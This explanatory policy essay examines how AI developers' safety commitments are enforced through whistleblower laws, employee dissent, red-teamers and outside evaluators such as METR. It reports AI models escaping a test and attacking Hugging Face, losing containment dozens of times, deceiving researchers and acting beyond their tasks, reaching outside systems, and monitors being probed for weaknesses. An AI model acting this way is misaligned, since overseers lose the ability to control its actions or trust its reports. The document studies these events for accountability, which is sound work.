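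*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, confirms that the bill covers independent contractors and former employees. All three people in the skipped-test example could therefore report the danger, wherever in the country they worked. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

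The third proposal, a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, is narrower. It would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it wouldn't require developers to tell employees about their rights or to run an anonymous reporting channel.

That draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois most. Section 1102.5 should remain enforceable because it applies to every industry. But if SB 53's framework duty lapsed, skipping a promised test would no longer violate state law, and the engineer would need a federal violation to report instead.

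The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill the draft's sponsors introduced in July, would require large developers to comply with their published frameworks and have an outside auditor check this every year. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law, so California employees could report a breach if the bill passes. The bill also counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. House committees received the bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

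Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to close some gaps in the whistleblower proposals. None of the proposals clearly prevents a company from cancelling an employee's shares, which can be worth more than several years' salary, and none covers unpaid outside testers. AIWI proposes extending the Grassley bill to anyone who has access to a system under a written agreement, and protecting employees who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would violate federal law or a state law on AI.

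### What developers promise their own staff

A company could fill most of these gaps itself by offering its staff more than the law requires. It could open its anonymous channel to contractors and to engineers outside the safety team, let them report breaches of voluntary promises, and guarantee in their contracts that they would never lose their shares for reporting.

The companies' published policies let employees report suspected violations of some voluntary promises. Anthropic's anonymous channel accepts reports of suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the engineer in the example could not safely make to the state. The October 2024 version of that policy also promised that Anthropic would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns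 about violations through a separate Raising Concerns Policy and commits the company to investigating them. Both companies judge the complaints about their own promises.

Most of the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed don't make clear who has the final say, so an employee may not know whose decision to challenge. A speak-up policy would be more useful if it named the person who must answer a complaint and let employees appeal to the board or to someone outside the company.

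Other contracts can undermine a good speak-up policy. OpenAI once made departing employees accept broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up shares they had already earned. After the terms became public in 2024, it apologised and promised to remove them. LawAI points out that the law still made such terms possible, since American courts usually let adults sign away their rights.

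SB 53 has since prohibited developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The federal proposals would only make such agreements unenforceable against someone who had already spoken. A March 2026 GAO report cited by Sayidali and colleagues found that employees often don't know that an agreement is unenforceable, so this protection may come too late.

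The SEC punishes companies for imposing agreements that could silence people, even if the agreements haven't silenced anyone. One such case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. An AI regulator with the same power could read a developer's standard contracts and act before any employee had to take a risk.

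## What happened when AI employees raised concerns

OpenAI's exit agreements came to light because a few people refused to sign them. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing. People who signed could not easily warn their colleagues, because the agreement barred them from mentioning that it existed.

The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled shares they had earned and never would. It also released them from the ban on criticising the company, except where the ban applied to both sides.

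This is the clearest success in the short history of AI employees raising concerns. The complaint was unusually easy to verify because the terms were in writing and a journalist could read them without access to a model. But someone had to be willing to risk nearly $2 million for a benefit that went mostly to other people. In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, few witnesses would report if they had that much to lose.

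### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to:

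- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Platformer objected that the signers called the company reckless but offered few details. The complaint is fair because readers could not check such a general accusation. But the signers argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details, so the letter would have looked much the same whether they knew of serious failures or only had a bad feeling.

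The letter and the dispute over exit agreements attracted official attention. That summer, a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI asking it to describe its non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and to say whom those channels reported to. The Office of Senator Schatz published the senators' letter.

OpenAI's retreat and California's SB 53, which requires an anonymous internal channel, have since brought some progress on the first two requests. There has been almost none on the fourth, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. On the culture of open criticism, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers could publish.

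### A warning that executives overruled

Months before OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Constantin (2026) reports this account in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, citing a letter that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October, which in turn cited The New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about the breach.

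The two employees seem to have been right. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has since built new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. A replay overstates how well a monitor works, because its designers already know what to look for. But even a monitor that detected the attack only after it began would have alerted OpenAI sooner than Hugging Face did.

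In this case, employees found the problem and reported it, but enforcement failed at the next step. The only people known to have heard the warning were also responsible for shipping the models on time. An anonymous channel would not have helped much if it led to the same executives. A right to take the dispute to someone with no release date to meet, such as the arbitrator in the Philadelphia transport workers' agreement, might have helped.

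### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. It dismissed Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who was its technical contact for METR; his colleague Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni between 28 September and 1 October 2026. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they were fired the week before. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI confirmed the firings the same day and defended them in a second public statement on 9 October, which some reports treat as the announcement.

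Each of the three describes a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, and removed sensitive details before sending anything |
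| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It also said all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI has not said publicly which rules they broke or what information they mishandled.

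A more specific account appeared later in October. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI also had reason to worry about security, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

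Disappearing messages make this dispute harder to settle. Someone leaking secrets would use them, but so would a careful person discussing a sensitive investigation, and afterwards neither can prove what they wrote. Greenblatt also worked for Redwood, which OpenAI had invited in, so some conversations with Redwood must have been legitimate.

METR could say what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. METR depends on developers for access, so its silence is weak evidence for either side.

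### What remains in dispute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The two sides disagree about whether confidential information left the company without permission, whether the rules were clear, and whether OpenAI's stated reasons were the real ones. Balesni called the firing "pretextual" and believes OpenAI punished all three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

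On the second point, OpenAI refers to clear policies, but Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Korbak could therefore have followed the rules as he understood them while a manager honestly believed that he had broken them. A dated copy of the policy and the messages that OpenAI objected to would do much to settle this, and OpenAI could show both to an arbitrator without publishing either.

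According to their letter, two of the three did work that involved outside safety organisations, and the third opened the wrong email. They are often called whistleblowers, but the letter doesn't describe them reporting a broken commitment to anyone. This matters legally because SB 53 protects reports to officials and certain colleagues but doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an employee fired for helping an evaluator too freely could have no claim under that law, even if everything they said was true.

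*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who support AI whistleblowers, draws attention to the timing. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, the company signed the White House accord, which calls for an external auditor. Two days later, according to Koch, it fired the employee who was its contact with an external auditor. The timing is awkward for OpenAI but doesn't prove much, because a company can want auditors and still want to decide who sends them what information.

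The dismissals could do more damage by discouraging the employees who stayed from speaking up. Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak and cannot tell what they are allowed to say. They were not neutral observers by then, and no survey of OpenAI's staff confirms their account. But one well-publicised event can silence many people, as when complaints to OSHA fell after the immigration raid in North Carolina. Employees who read that their employer had inspected colleagues' personal phones might hesitate even to call the state's hotline.

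OpenAI tried to reassure them. In an internal memo that it shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader also "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations in the researchers' letter:

- keep the promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company
- preserve monitorability, which means people's ability to follow what a model is thinking and doing
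- support open discussion with outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how employees may work with them

The last would be the easiest to carry out and the easiest for outsiders to check, because they would only need to see whether written rules exist. It would also protect OpenAI, which could then point to the rule an employee had broken.

### What officials did next

The 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The letter could embarrass OpenAI but couldn't force it to reply.

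California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power, and by mid-November he had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

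OpenAI will be able to answer these allegations in court, but the suit suggests another way to enforce a safety commitment. Its cover page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. If the state can punish a misleading statement about safeguards as an unfair business practice, SB 53's low fines and narrow definitions matter less.

The case also shows why employees can help even an official with subpoena power. Bonta knew that there were more than 80 incidents but could not get the details, while some of OpenAI's staff presumably know which records describe them. The complaint quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their warning supports the state's argument that the danger is serious, but a list of relevant test logs would be more useful to the state.

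### Earlier dismissals with two explanations

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling future AI systems, wrote a memo warning that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough from foreign spies, particularly China's. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. In an interview summarised in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he says that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it.

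OpenAI later fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* mentions that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, so office politics might also have played a part.

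In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

These cases are poor evidence of a pattern of retaliation. An employer that wanted to get rid of a critic would look for another reason, and an employee who had broken the rules might sincerely feel persecuted. Safety staff also handle unusually sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules by accident. No independent person examined the evidence and published a finding in any of these cases, so other employees had to guess what would get them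 fired.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In the same week as the three dismissals, OpenAI acted on safety findings by its own staff. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October as a major improvement at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks. Reuters reported in September that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend.

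Testers found a problem, and someone with authority applied the company's existing standard to it, so nobody had to become a whistleblower. Most successful safety work probably happens this way, and outsiders rarely hear about it.

Still, this was a favourable time for OpenAI to be cautious. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It was also under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. Customers did not wait long for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

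OpenAI was also less strict with GPT-6 Astra itself. Koch points out that OpenAI describes the model as harder to monitor in its own documentation, and began selling it two days after its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody can monitor. Outsiders therefore can't judge how firmly the company applies its standards from one decision to hold back a model, particularly as they can't see the scores of the models that passed.

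### Resigning to speak

Some researchers have concluded that they can speak freely only after leaving. At least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly in one week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". An OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plans to put ads in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users, and explained why in The New York Times.

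Some of these statements gave an enforcer much more to act on than others. A regulator can investigate a complaint about advertising because it concerns a particular product and harm, but can do very little with a warning about the state of the world. People who resign may stay vague out of loyalty, because they signed confidentiality agreements, or because their worry is general.

A later resignation had more influence. An Anthropic researcher left partly because of the Hugging Face attack and issued dire warnings about where the technology was heading. NPR reports that lawmakers and others outside the industry took notice. The attack had happened at a competitor, so the researcher was not exposing a secret. People probably took the warnings more seriously because they had just seen an example of the danger.

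Others have stayed and spoken to journalists anonymously. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

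"Many" could mean a dozen people or several hundred, and readers cannot question anonymous sources. Six days later, Anthropic announced its pause in public releases of new advanced models. The employees' doubts may have contributed to that decision, or managers may have shared them all along.

### Acting together

A company can dismiss three people much more easily than several hundred. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI.

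Only four current OpenAI employees had signed "Right to Warn" two years earlier, all anonymously. Signing may have become less frightening because so many colleagues were doing it, or because some executives had begun to call for a slowdown themselves. A letter that 1,000 people can sign can change a company's policy, but it has to be general. It can't disclose a failed test, and most of those who sign wouldn't know of one. Proving a breach still depends on the few people who saw it.

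In 2025, former OpenAI staff also joined independent experts in urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The attorneys general allowed a version of the plan but secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), requires the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders, when they make decisions about safety and security.

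Nobody can say how many of the 20 concessions the officials would have won without the letter. Still, the outcome is more durable than an apology because it is part of a written agreement with two states. It also strengthens the position of staff who appeal to the board. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter first to the Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation says oversees safety practices across the company.

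Unions have played a smaller part. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. One of their grievances was that Google had dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. This is a rare example of employees trying to organise partly because a company had dropped a commitment.

AI employees' best-known demands have been modest by the standards of workplace safety. The "Right to Warn" signers wanted channels for raising concerns and protection for people who raise them, and Korbak and colleagues wanted clear rules and continued access for auditors. Neither group asked for elected staff representatives, a joint safety committee or the power to halt releases, as Swedish safety representatives can halt dangerous work. AI researchers could probably ask for more, because competitors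 would readily hire many of them, which gives them more bargaining power than most workers have.

### Concerns that never become news

Nearly all these cases became public because of a conflict between the employee and the company. If a manager listens to a researcher and fixes a filter, nobody is dismissed and nobody has a reason to write an open letter. News reports therefore make AI developers look worse at handling concerns than they are. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is an exception, which reached the press because OpenAI cancelled a major release.

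But the record also omits employees who noticed a problem and said nothing, which makes the companies look better. They may have feared losing their shares, doubted their own judgement or assumed that a colleague would speak up. Nobody knows which omission is larger. OpenAI features in most of these cases, perhaps because it treats critics worse than its competitors do, or because it is more closely watched and has more employees who are willing to talk.

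Developers could provide better evidence without revealing anything dangerous. They could publish the number of concerns, the share that led to a change and the number of people who reported a concern and then left within a year, all from the quarterly reports that SB 53 already requires for their directors. An outside body could also survey staff confidentially, as Weil, Costa and Schneider did with retail and food service workers, and ask whether they had seen a safety commitment broken and kept quiet.

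## Red-teamers and outside evaluators as enforcers

Testers can sometimes find a broken commitment without waiting for an employee to speak up. If a company has promised that its filters will block help with biological weapons, a red-teamer can try to get past them and record what happens. But the company usually decides how much testers can see, and often what they can say afterwards.

### Who lets testers in, and who can remove them

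| Tester | Who grants access | Who controls the findings | Who can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red-teamer | The employer | The employer | The employer, or the tester by resigning |
| Paid contractor | The developer, or a testing firm it hires | Usually the developer, under a confidentiality agreement | The developer, often by offering no more work |
| Independent researcher | Anyone can buy access to a public model; the developer decides on anything more | The researcher, within the terms of service | The developer, by closing the account |
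| Outside evaluator | The developer, by agreement | The evaluator writes the report, but the developer can usually withhold confidential parts | Either side |

Staff red-teamers see the most because they can test unreleased models and look up company records. Contractors may run the same tests, but they lack the protection that California's whistleblower laws give employees.

The public evidence on contractors' terms is thin and old. When OpenAI invited experts to join a red-teaming network in 2023, it warned them that projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. The Financial Times reported that year that people who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI spent 10 to 40 hours on it, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. With jobs this short, a company can get rid of a difficult tester by offering no more work instead of dismissing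 them, and the tester would find it very hard to prove retaliation.

Independent researchers are freer to publish, but they can't test the more powerful models that companies keep for internal use. Companies sometimes give outside evaluators access to these models. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tested internal models and could read their step-by-step reasoning. Each company then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

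### From a finding to a consequence

Suppose an independent researcher finds a way past a developer's biological weapons filter. The researcher has to report it, and someone at the company has to reproduce it. Then either the company has to fix the filter, or the researcher has to publish the problem or take it to a regulator. The process can stall at any of these steps.

The researcher may not report a finding, because the test broke the terms of service and the company could close the account or sue. If the researcher does report it, the company may fail to reproduce it, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. If an attack works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time. With 30 attempts, that chance is 4%. The company may also have updated the model since the test, so a useful report has to record the version,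 the date and the number of attempts. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A fix can block only the exact attack reported. It also destroys evidence, because once the company replaces the filter, nobody outside can test the old one. Even a developer acting in good faith can leave a regulator with nothing to examine.

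Publication puts pressure on a company that ignores a report. Software security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. Publishing is harder to justify when the flaw could help someone make a weapon, particularly if the repair takes longer than 90 days. The researcher could instead announce that the filter failed and give the method only to the company and officials.

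Outsiders can also find incidents that a company has not disclosed. Koch writes that OpenAI kept at least one break-in by its AI agents quiet for weeks, until external investigators discovered it.

A regulator may not act on a referred finding even if it is correct. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't cover weak filters that nobody has exploited, and one successful attack doesn't prove that a developer broke its promise, because developers don't promise perfect filters. Even Anthropic's promise to do at least as well as its first-generation filters is hard for outsiders to check, because only Anthropic can provide the old filters for comparison.

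### Safe harbour for independent testers

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from being sued or losing their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They argued that AI companies' terms of service, which exist to stop misuse, also deter safety research. Some companies ran access programmes for chosen researchers, but these favoured a narrow group and left the company in control.

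The legal part of their proposal is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. The technical part protects researchers' accounts. For example, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal.

Someone seeking a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and the company's automatic systems can't tell the difference because an attack looks the same whoever types it. Vetting researchers in advance reduces this danger but also excludes self-taught testers without a university affiliation, who may be very good at this work. Appeals after a suspension are open to more people, but researchers lose their accounts while they wait.

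Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) dealt with the later steps in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They compared AI with software security, which has long had routines for handling reports from strangers, and recommended:

- standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, which would make findings easier to submit, reproduce and sort
- disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour
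- shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone whom the flaw might affect

Of these, the shared centre could matter most for enforcement. If an attack works on several companies' models, a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. The centre would also keep a dated copy of the report, so a company could not later deny receiving it.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also supported safe harbours for outside evaluators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned. They expected these protections to reveal more than developers disclose on their own. Bommasani had also worked on the 2024 proposal, so the two recommendations are not entirely independent. Despite this support, SB 53 contains no safe harbour for testers.

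Developers have been more willing to offer rewards, but with large exclusions. OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty paid for ordinary security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Google's October 2025 AI reward programme also excluded jailbreaks and asked users to report them through the product's feedback button. In 2025 OpenAI did offer $25,000 for a general jailbreak of its biological safeguards. Participants had to apply, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings.

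Such a bounty can improve a filter but do little for enforcement, because the company decides whether anyone else learns about the weakness. A regulator could fix this fairly easily by requiring every such agreement to let the tester report to officials.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims more often and in more detail than any outsider has publicly reviewed another developer's. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material. It warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

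The four later reviews, all from 2026, went further.

| Published | Question | What METR could use | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Could models up to Claude Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research? | Anthropic's February Risk Report and some non-public material | The risk was very low, but the report did not establish this |
| 20 October | Could misaligned models cause one? | Only the internal version of the August Risk Report | The risk was probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
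| 5 November | Was the August report right about automated research? | The private report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold |
| 5 November | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? | Eleven weeks of work at the company | About twice as fast as before, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible |

In May, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Part of the reassurance therefore came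 from observing the model after its release, and that evidence isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also agreed with Anthropic, with reservations. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

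Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but did neither. METR made minor edits after feedback but changed none of its conclusions.

The November assessment was much larger. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed them data on training, computing power, the scores of unreleased models, and its forecasts for a future model.

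This access affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Someone who tested only public models would have missed some of the acceleration.

But the 1.9 comes from a single index of test scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing it give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's confidence in a figure of about two therefore also depends on other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore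 know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR about what it means.

### Just below two

The clearest disagreement was over Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

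A regulator would struggle to call Anthropic's public statement false, since 1.97 is less than two. But it gave readers a poor idea of what the company believed, and nobody could have known that without reading the private version. An outside evaluator can catch misleading statements like this one, which a law against false statements wouldn't cover.

The number matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought the company had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

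On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. It did not concede that the July models had met the threshold. METR's work may have sped up the announcement, but Anthropic had the same data and might have reached the same conclusion on its own.

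An earlier episode provides better evidence that an outside review changed something. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

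Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because Anthropic had to prepare its records for someone else. METR's May review also seems to have had an effect, since METR wrote a second version to match the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Neither case involved a penalty, and METR did not stop or delay a release in either. METR published its reviews of the August report 14 and 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed.

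### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic promised to start giving this access without waiting for its competitors.

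Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started with METR. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings but can no longer veto publication. The October review came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to it under the old terms, so Anthropic could still have blocked it completely.

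Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has publicly done less. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR published the results on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI dismissed the employee who was its contact for METR. A METR employee had run a similar three-week test at Anthropic in the spring and found several new weaknesses there.

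These tests are useful, but an outside evaluator who spends three weeks at a company can't tell whether it keeps a promise all year. Under the White House accord, six companies must hire auditors, but they could satisfy the pledge while giving those auditors far less access than Anthropic gives METR.

### Whether a guest can be independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

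The last point is correct, and Amodei's comparison with banking fails there. A bank cannot ask its government supervisor to leave, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to be in the building and can't fine the company or order it to delay a model. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied ever meaning to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

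The objection about staffing is now weaker. Six people are still very few for a company this size, but METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can presumably hire more.

METR's closeness to Anthropic is harder to assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but it can hardly meet the operational part while it works on Anthropic's equipment with Anthropic's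 data.

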